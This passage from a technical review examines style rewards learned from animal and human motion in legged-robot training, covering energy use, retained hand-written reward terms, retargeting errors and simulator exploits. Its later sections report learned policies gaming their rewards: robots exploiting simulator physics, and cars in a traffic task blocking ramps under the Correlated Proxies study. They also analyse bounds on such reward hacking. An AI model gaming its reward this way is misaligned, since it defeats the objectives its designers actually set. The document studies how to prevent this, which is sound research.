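Escontrela and colleagues suggest that the robot moves efficiently because the style reward trains it to imitate the recorded dog, and the recordings capture some of the efficient ways of moving that dogs have evolved. They also credit the policy's ability to change the robot's gait as its speed changes.

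Li and colleagues warn against judging an imitation method by cost of transport or by how natural the motion looks, because both often reflect the demonstrations more than the algorithm. For example, a method trained on an economical trot will look more economical than the same method trained on a wasteful one.

Both accounts trace the energy saving to the data, but they differ on how much credit the method deserves. Escontrela and colleagues present low energy use as a benefit of training with adversarial motion priors. If Li and colleagues are right, any method that copied the same dog well enough would have produced a similar benefit. The 2022 experiment used only one imitation method and one dataset, so its results can't show which view is correct.

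Some evidence from another method supports Li and colleagues. In *Motion Priors Reimagined*, Zhang, Miki and colleagues (2025) trained a larger four-legged robot, ANYmal-D, on recordings of animals walking, pacing and cantering. They taught these movements with a tracking reward and no discriminator, then trained a second policy to adapt them to rough ground. In simulation on flat ground, the result had a lower cost of transport than a policy trained without motion data under similar rewards, so animal recordings can save energy without a style reward.

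But Zhang and colleagues also suggest that the energy savings may not depend on motion data. Their comparison policy had learned to move by jumping, probably because its reward did too little to discourage vertical movement, and any method that stopped the jumping would have saved energy. They say motion data still needs to be compared with an explicit energy penalty.

A dog's energy efficiency might not carry over to the A1, which has a different distribution of mass and uses electric motors instead of muscles and tendons. Fu and colleagues point out that reference motion can look realistic without being efficient for a particular robot, and Bellegarda and Ijspeert make the same point about robots whose bodies differ from the animal's. One way to test the evolutionary explanation would be to train a policy on motion that didn't come from an animal. Escontrela and colleagues mention that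 the discriminator can also learn from movements that an animator creates in Blender, a 3D graphics program, but they give no cost of transport for a policy trained that way.

### A repeat with the opposite result

The closest independent repeat found that the style reward used more energy. Wang, Viswanathan and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding Energy-Efficient Locomotion through Impact Mitigation Rewards*, used the same type of discriminator, 4.5 seconds of dog motion, and a hand-designed reward modelled on the one from 2022. Their robot was Husky v.2, which can walk and is also designed to fly. These are its costs of transport on flat ground:

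| Speed (m/s) | Style reward | Hand-designed terms | Extra cost of style reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.63 | 1.08 | 51% |
| 1.5 | 1.22 | 0.89 | 37% |
| 2.0 | 1.06 | 0.83 | 28% |

On rough terrain, the hand-designed terms also used less energy at all three speeds.

This is not an exact replication, and some of the differences put the style reward at a disadvantage. Husky carries a propeller at each knee, so its legs are even less like a dog's than the A1's. The policy with the style reward did not receive the robot's linear and angular velocity as inputs, while the policy with the hand-designed terms did. The hand-designed reward also included a penalty for deviating from a set body height, and its bonus for long steps had a weight of 0.01 instead of 1. Any of these differences could have affected the result. Even so, the energy saving is not a general property of style rewards or dog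 recordings, because on Husky the style reward led to up to 51 percent higher energy use.

Wang and colleagues think that the style reward copies the dog's visible movements but misses how its body absorbs impacts. They added a reward, calculated from the robot's mass distribution, for leg positions that soften landings. This lowered the cost of transport of policies trained with the style reward by 18 percent at 1 metre per second, but by only 3 percent at 2 metres per second. Even with the added term, these policies used more energy than policies trained with the hand-designed terms alone. Adding the term to the hand-designed reward also improved it, so policies trained without dog motion had been landing too hard as well.

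### How strong was the 2022 baseline?

Results from Kordos and colleagues suggest that the hand-designed reward in 2022 was easy to beat on energy. They compared their own method, which uses no motion data, with a reward from Rudin and colleagues, the same source that Escontrela and colleagues drew on. Across 12 training runs for each, the average cost of transport in simulation was 0.28 for their method and 0.64 for the older reward, a reduction of 56 percent. The two followed speed commands about equally well and handled similarly difficult terrain. The robot was a Go2 and the reward was not identical to the 15-term version, so this doesn't prove that the A1 baseline was equally wasteful. It does show that energy use under a reward of this kind can be cut by more than half without recorded dog motion.

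An energy penalty also needs suitable training terrain. When Fu and colleagues kept their penalty but trained on perfectly flat ground, all ten runs produced tilted, unstable gaits. They had to train on slightly uneven ground to get good ones. On that terrain, the energy penalty had many of the same effects as the usual hand-designed terms. Torque, changes in torque, foot slip, joint speed and action size all fell during training, although the reward had no separate terms for them.

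Motion data might save energy by steering training towards a decent gait. Bellegarda and Ijspeert also trained a policy that was free to coordinate its legs in any way, and in most cases it was not the most efficient. They conclude that training can get stuck on a poor gait. A recording of a dog could help a policy avoid that, even if the dog's gait isn't the best one for the robot. This would fit the mixed results, because the recording would save energy when the hand-designed reward had produced a wasteful gait, and increase energy use when that reward had already produced a gait that suited the robot better than the dog's.

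Two more training runs on the A1 would test much of this. One would add a penalty on mechanical power to the 13 hand-designed terms. If the gap in cost of transport closed, that would suggest the 2022 saving was due more to the missing penalty than to the dog's recorded motion. The other would replace the style reward with a tracking reward on the same recordings. A similar saving would support Li and colleagues' view that the data matters more than the algorithm.

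## Which hand-designed terms later systems kept

In the 2022 experiment, the style reward replaced all 13 hand-designed terms. Most engineers who have since used style rewards on real robots have put hand-designed terms back.

According to *ADP*, a system that Jinze Wu and colleagues published in 2023 combined a style reward and a task reward with "regularization" terms, the usual name for penalties on such things as torque and jerky actions. Other groups borrowed from it. Wu, Dong and colleagues based their reward on that system's when they trained an A1 to keep walking when a motor weakens (*Adaptive Control Strategy for Quadruped Robots in Actuator Degradation Scenarios*, 2023). Miao, Sun and colleagues trained an A1 to follow commands for body height and tilt as well as speed, and describe their regularization terms as similar to those of Jinze Wu's system (*PALO*, 2025). Jinze Wu's own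 group extended the method to five gaits on a Unitree Go1 (Wu, Xue and Qi, *Learning Multiple Gaits within Latent Space for Quadruped Robots*, 2023).

Three humanoid systems from 2026 have detailed reward tables. Shen, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *DAMP*, trained the 1.2-metre Noetix N2 to cross stairs and kerbs without cameras. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *PDM*, trained the 1.5-metre PM01 to walk, crawl, climb onto boxes and flip. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Push the Limit*, trained a 1.8-metre humanoid that ran 100 metres in 14 seconds. All the systems in this table ran on real robots:

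| System | Robot | Reference motion | Task terms | Other hand-designed terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escontrela and colleagues | A1 | 4.5 seconds of dog motion capture | 2 | None |
| Wu, Xue and Qi | Go1 | 20 seconds of computed gaits | Speed, turning, body height | Torque, joint acceleration, contact schedule and others |
| Wu, Dong and colleagues | A1 | Expert motion | 2 | 8 |
| Miao and colleagues | A1 | Walking by an earlier policy | Speed, turning, body height, tilt | Similar to the 2023 system |
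| Shen and colleagues | N2 | Expert demonstrations | 2 | 12 |
| Zhang, Luo and colleagues | PM01 | Human motion capture | 2 for walking | 9, plus gait terms for walking and stairs |
| Huang and colleagues | 1.8-metre humanoid | 268 seconds of human motion capture | 3 | 18 |

Huang and colleagues' system kept the most hand-designed reward terms of any discussed here, even though it had 60 times as much reference motion as the robot-dog experiment.

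### Posture and gait terms mostly stayed

The next table compares the weights in the four later lists with those in the 2022 reward that had no style reward. The terms in the first six rows protect the hardware, the next three keep the motion smooth, and the rest prescribe posture or gait. The formulas and robots differ, so a larger number does not always mean a stronger penalty.

| Term | A1, 2022, no style reward | A1, 2023 | N2 | PM01 | 1.8-metre humanoid |
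|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torque | −0.00001 | −0.0001 | – | −0.00002 | – |
| Torque near or past its limit | −0.0002 | – | – | – | −0.01 (two terms) |
| Energy or power | – | – | −0.001 | −0.0004 | −0.005 |
| Joint-angle limits | −10 (two terms) | – | −5 | −10 | −5 |
| Joint speed or its limit | – | – | −10 | −0.001 | −5 |
| Contact force | −1 | – | −0.01 | – | −0.01 |
| Joint acceleration | −0.00000025 | −0.00000025 | −0.00000025 | −0.00000005 | −0.00000025 |
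| Change in the action | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.1 and −0.04 | −0.1 |
| Size of the action | – | −0.3 | – | – | – |
| Tilt of the trunk | −0.01 | −2 | +0.5 | – | +1 |
| Speed of rolling and pitching | −0.05 | −0.05 | – | – | −0.05 |
| Vertical speed of the trunk | −2 | – | – | – | – |
| Trunk height, angular momentum, foot spacing | – | – | – | – | +1, +1, −5 |
| Distance from a default pose | – | – | +0.5 (two terms) | – | −0.1 to −2 (three terms) |
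| Time feet spend in the air | +1 | +1 | +3 | Some tasks | – |
| Foot sliding | – | – | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| Contacts by other body parts | −1 | −0.5 | −50 | −0.1 | −1 |
| A fall | −0.5 | – | – | – | – |

(Positive weights on tilt and default pose belong to bonuses for a level trunk and for staying near the pose.)

Posture and gait account for 22 of the 47 hand-designed terms in the four later lists, even though one might expect the recording to cover both and leave only hardware and smoothness to the engineer. On the N2, the bonus for time in the air can add up to 1.5 per step, more than the 1.2 available for matching the commanded speed. *TAGA* (2026), another humanoid system with a style reward, also penalizes body tilt and departures from a standard pose.

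Only the penalties on vertical trunk speed and on falls are missing from all four later lists. *Experience-Learning Inspired Two-Step Reward Method for Efficient Legged Locomotion Learning* (2024) describes a system for a six-legged robot that still penalizes vertical trunk speed. That system does clearly replace one hand-written term, the gait reward, which it uses on flat ground and swaps for a style reward when training moves to varied terrain. The penalties for stability, smoothness and safety apply in both stages.

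The PM01 system comes closest to the expected pattern. Zhang, Luo and colleagues wrote no terms for what the movement should look like in crawling, two-legged jumping, getting up, climbing or flipping. For walking and stair climbing, they added terms for foot clearance and stance duration, and gave ordinary AMP the same terms for a fair comparison. AMP learned those two tasks but failed in simulation on the tasks without such terms, while their own variant, which trains a second policy to supply the reference motion, succeeded. An ordinary style reward may therefore need some help from gait terms, though the tasks also differed in difficulty.

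A style reward sometimes gives less precise control than an engineer wants. Wu, Xue and Qi found motion priors "too soft" to make the Go1 follow a user's detailed gait commands, so they added a schedule for when each foot should be on the ground. They penalized the robot for pressing a foot down when it should be in the air, or moving it when it should be on the ground. For example, pressing down with 50 newtons at the wrong time incurs a penalty of 1 − e^(−1) ≈ 0.63 before weighting.

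All three humanoid lists also include a penalty for sliding feet, which the 2022 list did not. Motion data may have added to the sliding, because a policy can learn the foot sliding that retargeting introduces.

Every later list in the table penalizes joint acceleration, changes in the action, contacts by other body parts, and either torque or energy. All three humanoid lists also include joint limits. The weight on joint acceleration is the same in three of the four later lists, the 2022 baseline, and the Go1's reward, although the robots weigh from about 12 to 70 kilograms. Engineers probably copied it between projects instead of tuning it each time.

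### Motor limits are not in the recording

Huang and colleagues say their robot needs an energy penalty to keep joint power within what its motors can supply. People move with muscles, so recordings of them cannot show a motor's limits. The robot's leg motors can deliver at most 330 newton-metres, and at the highest speed tested on hardware, the hip and knee motors ran at about 99 percent of their torque limits.

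Safety terms can also protect parts other than motors. *Learning to Walk in Costume* (2025) uses human motion capture to train Cosmo, a humanoid that wears decorative shells. The reward includes safety terms that protect the shells from hard impacts, which the people in the recordings did not need to do.

The discriminator usually doesn't receive motor effort as an input either. Huang and colleagues give theirs 96 numbers per frame, covering joint angles and speeds, the positions of body parts, the trunk's velocity and whether each foot is on the ground. These inputs don't include torques or actions, so the discriminator could still fail to detect rapidly switching motor targets.

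Reference motion produced by a simulated robot includes actions, so a discriminator could in principle learn smoothness from it. Zhang, Luo and colleagues added actions to the discriminator's inputs and found a negligible effect, possibly because the recent movements already contained much of the same information. They kept both penalties on action changes for the real robot. *ADP* still has a separate regularization reward, even though its discriminator receives contact forces.

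### What happens when engineers remove a term

The most useful experiment would keep the style reward, remove the torque, smoothness and joint-limit terms, and measure the effect on the motors. No such result seems to have been published for these systems. Several papers remove the style reward instead, which tests what it contributes but not whether it can replace the other terms.

One ablation does remove a hand-designed term. In *T-GMP*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained Kuavo, a full-size humanoid, with a style reward that depends on the terrain. They added a penalty for bringing the toes too close to an obstacle and for standing with part of the sole unsupported. In simulation, removing this penalty lowered the success rate on descending stairs from 93.75 to 85.94 percent. On the other six terrains, it fell by less than 3 percentage points or stayed the same.

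This makes sense because a stride can be natural even if the foot lands a few centimetres too far forward on a step. The result shows that a style reward can miss something important about foot placement. It does not bear on torque or smoothness, and the penalty was new, not one of the 13 from 2022.

The 2022 hardware trials are still the best evidence that a robot can work without the remaining terms. But those trials used the A1, a light robot, on mostly easy ground, while the later systems climb stairs or sprint near their motors' limits. Some of their penalties may be necessary for those tasks, and others may have been kept out of habit without being tested.

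### Replacement or one more term

The style reward may have replaced the terms that were hardest to write and left the routine ones. The copied joint-acceleration weight supports this view. The PM01 also supports it, because a reward that describes how a humanoid should crawl or get up from the floor would be much harder to write than a torque penalty. The routine terms still needed some tuning. For flips and box climbing, Zhang, Luo and colleagues multiplied the main penalty on action changes by five, and for box climbing they also dropped the energy penalty.

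The other reading is that engineers added the style reward to a list of terms they would have written anyway. This reading fits the N2 and the sprinting humanoid better. Their lists have 12 and 18 terms besides the task terms, while Seo and colleagues trained humanoids to walk with fewer than ten terms in total and no motion data. The N2 list even has two default-posture terms, one for all the joints and one for the upper body.

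The style reward improved performance in these systems. In simulations by Miao and colleagues, it made little difference on flat ground, but on stairs and scattered obstacles the policy without it kept colliding and completed almost none of the task. The policy with it finished every simulated test and completed 44 of 45 hardware trials across nine terrains. Shen and colleagues also found that removing the style reward made the N2 less stable, though removing a component that helps the policy estimate its state did more damage. Neither comparison replaced the style reward with a full set of hand-designed terms, so a better hand-designed reward might have closed the gap.

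How many hand-designed terms a style reward learned from recorded motion can replace seems to depend on the movement. For ordinary walking, engineers already have a list of terms that works, and they tend to keep it when they add a style reward. They have no standard list for crawling or getting up after a fall, so reference motion saves them from writing more of the terms by hand.

Task terms also need as much thought as before. At high speed, a humanoid's trunk twists back and forth with each stride, so a reward for matching a turning rate penalizes normal running. Huang and colleagues rewarded the direction of travel instead. In simulation at 6.5 metres per second, their robot turned with a radius of 24 metres, compared with 147 metres under the usual turning-rate reward and the same style reward.

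### Where the design work went

Some of the work shifted from writing reward terms to producing reference motion. Miao and colleagues first trained the A1 on flat ground with hand-designed terms and no style reward, then used recordings of that policy's walking as the reference motion for harder terrain, so the style reward still depended indirectly on hand-designed terms. Wu, Xue and Qi computed ten two-second trajectories, one slow and one fast for each gait. Guo and colleagues built each type of terrain in a motion-capture studio and recorded people crossing it. Retargeting left some motions with floating feet or too much tilt, so they trained a separate policy on each terrain to turn the recordings into movements the robot could perform.

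Engineers also have to select and sort the clips. Zhang, Luo and colleagues trimmed existing recordings to the part each task needed and captured the missing movements themselves. They warn that when a policy learns badly, it can be hard to tell whether the motion data or the training settings caused the problem. Huang and colleagues divided their data into standing, turning in place, walking and running, and used a separate discriminator for each. With one discriminator for all four, the robot turned in place at 0.08 radians per second instead of the commanded 0.6. With separate discriminators, it reached 0.59.

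The discriminator's inputs need tuning too. The Go1 system uses 30 numbers per frame and Huang and colleagues use 96, over four frames. In *ADP*, the success rate in recovering from pushes was 91 percent with its usual window of eight steps, 49 percent with four, and 34 percent with sixteen.

The weight of the style reward also varies between systems. It was 0.65 in the robot-dog experiment and is 0.8 in *In-between Motion Generation Based Multi-Style Quadruped Robot Locomotion* (2025), which gives its regularization terms a group weight of 0.5. Huang and colleagues weight the style reward at 0.2 and then halve it, while their main speed term has a weight of 5 and a further factor of 0.8, so it can add 4 per step. Judging by these weights alone, their style reward looks almost irrelevant.

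The effective balance between the rewards is very different from what the published weights suggest. Huang and colleagues report that a robot that stands still when told to walk loses about 0.08 per step in speed reward, or 4 times the 0.02-second control step. Their program therefore seems to multiply the hand-written terms, but not the style reward, by the step length. Their discriminator gives a recorded turning clip a score of 1.38, which makes the style reward 0.2 × 0.5 × 1.38 ≈ 0.14 per step. Good imitation can thus earn more than perfect speed tracking, and an engineer who copied the published weights into a program that scales rewards differently would be training on a different reward.

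## Does staying close to real motion rule out simulator exploits?

Even if engineers keep most of their hand-designed terms, a style reward would be worth having if it stopped policies from exploiting the simulator. In the 2022 results, the A1's feet stopped vibrating once the policy also had to move like a dog. The case for expecting the same with other exploits rests on four premises:

1. Exploits look different from the movements of real animals and people.
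2. The robot is physically able to perform the reference motion.
3. The discriminator's inputs reveal the difference between the exploit and the reference motion.
4. The exploit costs more in style reward than it gains in task reward.

If all four hold for an exploit, training should steer away from it. If any one fails, the exploit can survive.

### Do exploits look unnatural?

The A1's vibration and the robotic fish's flutter look unnatural. Research outside robotics gives some broader support for the idea that exploits depart from ordinary behavior. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) studied reward hacking in five simulated tasks. Each task had a "base policy" that behaved in an ordinary way, and a flawed reward that agreed reasonably well with the real objective in the situations the base policy usually reached. Policies trained on the flawed reward mostly ended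 up in situations that the base policy almost never reached. In a traffic simulator that rewarded average speed, the controlled cars blocked the on-ramps by stopping there indefinitely, which human drivers hardly ever do, so that highway traffic could flow freely.

None of the five tasks involved a walking robot, and in all of them the reward was wrong, not the physics. But the same logic plausibly applies to simulators. Engineers check them mainly on ordinary movements, so the errors they miss are more likely to affect unusual ones.

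The known examples of simulator exploits are probably a biased sample, because people usually notice an exploit when the motion looks strange. If a trot looks normal in simulation but slips on a real floor, an engineer will probably blame the sim-to-real gap without checking for an exploit.

A policy that follows recorded human motion can still depend heavily on the simulator. Araújo and colleagues trained policies in Isaac Sim to follow retargeted human clips, then ran them in MuJoCo with realistic sensor noise and communication delays. A policy that followed a 68-second dance completed 96 percent of trials in Isaac Sim but 51 percent in MuJoCo. This isn't a clear case of exploitation, because the retargeted dance contained sudden jumps in the waist angle and the MuJoCo test was harder in several ways. Most of the other policies did about equally well in both simulators.

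### Can the robot perform the reference motion?

Retargeting usually matches positions and ignores forces, so it can produce movements that the robot cannot perform. The imitation reward can then encourage simulator exploits instead of preventing them. Suppose a retargeted leap needs 100 newton-metres of torque at the knee, the real motor can deliver 80, and the simulated motor has no limit. A policy that uses the full 100 matches the reference more closely and earns more reward, but only because the simulated motor is unrealistic. Similarly, if the reference foot sits below the floor, a policy may earn more reward by pressing its foot into a simulated floor that is too soft.

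The 21 motion sequences that Araújo and colleagues tested show how much such errors matter. They took four versions of each sequence, three from open-source retargeting methods and one from the robot's manufacturer, and trained a policy on every version. For 14 of the sequences, nearly every trial succeeded whichever version the policy followed. For the other seven, the version made a large difference:

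- One method placed the robot up to 60 centimetres below the ground in two long dances. The policies trained on those versions completed none of their 100 trials in Isaac Sim, while every other version of the same dances succeeded at least 99 percent of the time.
- Another method let the legs pass through each other in a stop-and-go run. The policy succeeded in 20 percent of trials, compared with 98 and 100 percent for the two best versions.

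Some failures had causes other than an impossible movement. For one turning clip, the success rate in MuJoCo rose from 14 to 100 percent when the clip started 49 frames later, probably because the robot could get into the new starting pose safely.

In *OmniRetarget*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured both the errors and the resulting policies. Their method forbids penetration and foot sliding outright while it searches for a pose. They compared it with three others, including GMR, developed by Araújo and colleagues. "Contact kept" is the share of the intended contact time during which the robot's hands or feet touch what they should.

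| Motion | Method | Time with penetration | Deepest penetration | Stance time with sliding feet | Contact kept | Policy success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving objects | PHC | 68% | 5.1 cm | 5% | 96% | 71% |
| Moving objects | GMR | 83% | 8.5 cm | 2% | 99% | 51% |
| Moving objects | VideoMimic | 60% | 7.5 cm | 12% | 77% | 4% |
| Moving objects | OmniRetarget | 0% | 1.3 cm | 0% | 96% | 82% |
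| Crossing terrain | PHC | 66% | 7.7 cm | 15% | 45% | 53% |
| Crossing terrain | GMR | 91% | 5.7 cm | 4% | 67% | 79% |
| Crossing terrain | VideoMimic | 83% | 6.0 cm | 14% | 47% | 52% |
| Crossing terrain | OmniRetarget | 1% | 1.4 cm | 0% | 72% | 95% |

The cleanest references produced the best policies, but penetration alone does not explain the ranking. On terrain, GMR had the most penetration but the second-highest success rate. Yang and colleagues think keeping the right contacts mattered most there. Policies can also succeed despite moderate errors in the references. On flat-ground motions, feet in the manufacturer's dataset slid for 6 percent of their stance time and sank up to 3.2 centimetres into the ground, but the policies trained on it succeeded every time.

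Sometimes a robot has to depart from the recording to succeed. Yang and colleagues trained a G1 to run at a wall, push off and flip. A person's foot bends at the arch and keeps its grip on the wall, but the robot's foot is rigid and has to lie flatter against it. The team therefore removed the reward for matching the foot's orientation and raised the permitted position error for the hands and feet from 0.25 to 0.5 metres. The real robot then completed the flip in all five attempts.

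Impossible torques are harder to spot than sliding feet, because they don't show in the pose. *SPARK* (Wang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) computes references that obey the robot's equations of motion, torque limits and friction limits. One of its tests used a forward jump, edited to go higher. A falling body takes √(2h/g) seconds to drop a height h, so a drop of 0.20 metres takes 0.20 seconds and one of 0.28 metres takes 0.24. Raising the jump by 40 percent without slowing it down would therefore require stronger gravity. The researchers stretched the timing to match, but a policy trained on that edit still tracked it much less accurately than one trained on the fully corrected version.

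Wang, Liao and colleagues also trained policies on a side flip. When the reference had clean contacts but ignored forces, progress stalled for about 500 training iterations around the point in the flip where the robot is upside down. With the physically consistent reference, the stall was much shorter, and adding a reward for matching the computed torques shortened training further. But when they only added standing phases before and after an ordinary jump, all the references led to similar final accuracy. Correcting the forces seems to matter mainly for violent or heavily edited movements. They do not report how often the uncorrected references exceeded the motors' limits.

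Adjusting the weight of the imitation reward cannot fix an impossible reference motion. According to *Shooting for Contact* (2026), a strong tracking reward pulls the policy towards the impossible movement, while a weak one lets the policy drift from the intended movement. *Kinodynamic Motion Retargeting for Humanoid Locomotion via Multi-Contact Whole-Body Trajectory Optimization* (2026) also proposes repairing the reference before training, using a method that can include motor limits.

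All of these experiments used tracking rewards. A style reward doesn't require the policy to match a particular frame, so the policy can avoid the worst parts of the data. But Zhang, Luo and colleagues point out that retargeting errors can make it easy for the discriminator to tell the policy's motion from the reference.

### Feasible in the simulator or on the robot?

Several recent methods generate the reference motion inside a physics simulator, which removes most of the sliding and sinking. *Direct Dynamic Retargeting for Humanoid Imitation Learning from Videos* (Roux, De Matteïs and colleagues, 2026) counts a movement as feasible if some sequence of motor commands produces it in the simulator. *OmniTrack* (2026) trains a policy to follow human motion in simulation and uses the resulting movement as the reference. Zhang, Luo and colleagues also take their reference from a tracking policy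 that runs in the training simulator.

"Feasible" here means feasible in the simulator. If the simulated floor has too much grip, a movement that needs the extra grip counts as feasible. The retargeting is also a search. The solver that Roux and colleagues use tries 1,024 command sequences, refines the best ten, and repeats this five times for every fiftieth of a second of motion. It scores each sequence only by how closely the robot's body follows the person's. If exploiting a flaw in the contact model would bring the robot closer to the person, the solver could find a way to do it. The exploit would then be part of the reference motion, and a discriminator trained on that motion would reward it.

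The limited hardware evidence from Roux and colleagues is fairly reassuring. They trained a full-size humanoid, the H1-2, to follow a person's walk and compared its foot contacts with contacts marked by hand. The two disagreed in 3.7 percent of frames in simulation and 9.4 percent on the real robot. That is one run of one slow movement, and faster movements are harder. In simulation, their method kept the robot's pelvis within 10 centimetres of the reference in 56 percent of runs across 236 motion-capture clips and three humanoids. They attribute most failures to clips too fast for the robot.

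A reference motion can also pass in simulation and still be poor. Roux and colleagues compared their method with an older one that also produces physically simulated references but tracks joint angles. On the H1-2, policies trained on the older method's references had about twice the error in hand and foot position, because each policy reproduced the mistakes in its reference. An engineer could check for simulator errors by running the tracking policy on the real robot and keeping only the movements it completes there.

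### What the discriminator can detect

A recording contains no forces, so an ordinary style reward can miss an exploit that mainly shows up in them. In *ADP*, Lee and colleagues gave the discriminator forces and momentum instead of joint angles. They first computed walking, running and turning for a simplified version of the G1 humanoid, consisting of a single rigid body with two feet that push on the ground. They then trained four policies in simulation:

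- a policy with task rewards only
- a policy with AMP, whose discriminator received joint angles, joint speeds and the positions and orientations of the ends of the limbs
- a policy with an "adversarial dynamics prior", whose discriminator received the velocity of the centre of mass, the angular momentum and its rate of change, the force on each foot, and whether each foot was on the ground
- a policy with a written formula that rewarded closeness to typical reference values of the same forces and momentum, without a discriminator

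The reference data for the last three came from the same computed trajectories, so differences in demonstration quality should not explain the results. For AMP, the team used inverse kinematics to turn the trajectories into full-body motion. The team trained all four policies with the same learning algorithm, domain randomization and pushes, then tested them in simulation by abruptly changing the robot's velocity by 3 metres per second forwards, backwards or to either side.

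| Policy | Recovered without falling | Recovery time | Error in speed after the push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task rewards only | 5.5% | 10.5 s | 2.89 m/s |
| Written formula | 14.1% | 9.7 s | 2.68 m/s |
| AMP | 73.4% | 4.8 s | 1.30 m/s |
| Dynamics prior | 91.4% | 2.5 s | 0.84 m/s |

The last two columns partly repeat the first, because Lee and colleagues assigned every fall fixed penalty values. They also looked for the strongest push from which each policy recovered at least 80 percent of the time, and report a 16.7 percent advantage over AMP. That advantage is a single step of 0.5 metres per second in their test. The figure for AMP is also puzzling, because it corresponds to the 3-metre-per-second push, from which AMP recovered only 73.4 percent of the time.

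Lee and colleagues then removed inputs from the discriminator one at a time. Success fell from 91.4 percent to 82.0 percent without the foot forces, 45.3 percent without angular momentum, and 30.5 percent without the indicator of which feet were on the ground. It fell to 28.1 percent when the discriminator received a single step instead of eight consecutive ones. The forces, the only input that a recording cannot supply, therefore mattered least. Software can estimate ground contact from the height and speed of a recorded foot, and calculate angular momentum from the retargeted movement and the robot's masses. Ordinary motion capture with better-chosen inputs might therefore provide much of the improvement.

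Another test measured how quickly a sideways push shows up in each kind of input. The forces and momentum deviated from their reference values by up to 6.0 times the normal amount and took 20 milliseconds to get halfway to that peak. The joint angles and speeds reached 4.3 times the normal amount and took 160 milliseconds to get halfway. The joint data still scored 0.98 on a scale where 1 means the measurements before and after the push separate perfectly, so a discriminator that receives only joint data can detect a hard push, but later than one that receives forces and momentum.

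All of these measurements come from simulation. Lee and colleagues show the real G1 recovering after being pushed by hand, but they did not count successes. They also acknowledge that AMP might have done better with high-quality motion capture than with computed trajectories.

They tested recovery from pushes, not simulator exploits, but a discriminator with force inputs could in principle catch exploits in which the motion looks normal. Their reference trajectories limit the sideways force on each foot to a fixed fraction of the downward force. Suppose engineers set that fraction to 0.5 to match the real floor, while the simulated floor allows 1.0. A trot in which each foot pushes sideways with 0.8 times its downward force might have ordinary joint angles, but those forces would never occur in the reference, so the discriminator could penalize it. This works only if the reference uses the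 right friction limit and the simulator reports forces correctly. If the contact model underestimates the force of a hard landing, the discriminator receives the same wrong value.

### When does an exploit pay?

Suppose an exploit raises the task reward by G per step and lowers the style reward by L. It increases the total reward if

task weight × G > style weight × L

or, equivalently, if G is greater than L × (style weight ÷ task weight). This table gives the task gain at which an exploit breaks even:

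| Style loss | Task 0.35, style 0.65 | Task 0.5, style 0.5 | Task 0.8, style 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.11 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| 0.2 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

In the robot-dog experiment, the task reward could not exceed 1.5, and a robot that stood still when told to walk at 1 metre per second already earned about 0.87. An exploit could therefore add at most about 0.63 to the task reward for standing still, too little to offset a 0.6 drop in the style reward at the 2022 weights of 0.35 for task and 0.65 for style. With weights of 0.8 for task and 0.2 for style, an exploit with the same style drop would increase the total reward if it raised the task reward from 1.27 to just over 1.42.

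The style reward could easily outweigh what the A1 gained by vibrating. Judging by the average speeds, vibrating raised the task reward by only about 0.04, so at the 2022 weights a style loss of just over 0.02 was enough to outweigh the gain. Even with weights of 0.8 for task and 0.2 for style, a style loss of 0.16 would have been enough. The disappearance of the vibration is therefore weak evidence that a style reward would prevent exploits that gain much more.

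The style reward always lies between 0 and 1, so no movement can lose more than 1 per step before weighting. Any exploit that gains more task reward per step than the style weight divided by the task weight therefore increases the total reward. At the 2022 weights, this threshold is 1.86, which is above the maximum task reward of 1.5. With a task weight of 0.8 and a style weight of 0.2, it is only 0.25. The dynamics prior in *ADP* also limits the penalty, because it uses the same bounded formula multiplied by a constant.

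Zhang, Luo and colleagues use a reward with no lower limit. It is the logarithm of how common a state is in the reference divided by how common it is under the policy. A state that is 1,000 times as common under the policy as in the reference scores −6.9, and one that is a million times as common scores −13.8. The penalty therefore keeps growing as movements get stranger, whereas the bounded reward is close to 0 in both cases. But they warn that if the reward's weight is too high, the policy can end up matching the reference without doing its task.

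Comparing rewards one step at a time also misses exploits that are brief but valuable. The robot from the earlier example, which walks a little too slowly, receives 0.93 per step at the 2022 weights, or up to 93 over the rest of a long episode. Suppose it stumbles and can avoid falling only with a kick that works because the simulated floor pushes back too hard. If the robot loses the entire weighted style reward of 0.49 per step for the ten steps of the kick, it loses about 4.9. If it falls, it can lose up to 93. The same weights that discourage constant vibration therefore favor the kick.

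### A bound on the harm from a wrong reward

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a policy that stays close enough to a trusted one can do only limited harm, even if its reward is wrong. They call the reward used in training the proxy reward and the designer's real objective the true reward. The theorem is

[J(π, R) − J(base, R)] / σ ≥ (1/r) × { [J(π, R̃) − J(base, R̃)] / σ̃ − √((1 − r²) × χ²) }

The symbols have these meanings:

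- π is the trained policy and "base" is the trusted one.
- R is the true reward and R̃ the proxy reward.
- J is a policy's average reward per step, with later steps discounted.
- σ and σ̃ are the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards over the states and actions that the base policy visits.
- r is the correlation between the two rewards over those same states and actions, and must be above 0.
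- χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' occupancy measures. To calculate it, divide how often the trained policy visits each state and action by how often the base policy does, subtract 1, and average over the trained policy's visits. It is 0 if the two policies behave identically.

The left side is the improvement in true reward over the base policy. The right side is the improvement in proxy reward minus a penalty for moving away from the base policy. Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy reward improves by one standard deviation. If χ² is 2.25, the penalty is √(0.36 × 2.25) = 0.9, and the true reward improves by at least (1 − 0.9)/0.8 ≈ 0.13 standard deviations. If χ² is 4, the penalty is 1.2 and the bound falls to −0.25, so the new policy could be worse than the base policy.

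The proof starts with both rewards standardized under the base policy. The proxy reward then equals r times the true reward plus √(1 − r²) times a leftover part with mean 0 and variance 1. A new policy can hack the proxy reward by raising only the leftover part, which raises the proxy without raising the true reward. But by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, it can't raise the leftover part's average by more than √χ². Subtracting the leftover part's largest possible contribution from the average proxy reward and dividing by r gives the theorem.

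Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea by training policies with a penalty on this divergence, which they estimated with a discriminator. The tasks were controlling traffic, managing a pandemic, dosing insulin, training a chatbot, and watering tomatoes in a simple grid world. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs (higher is better).

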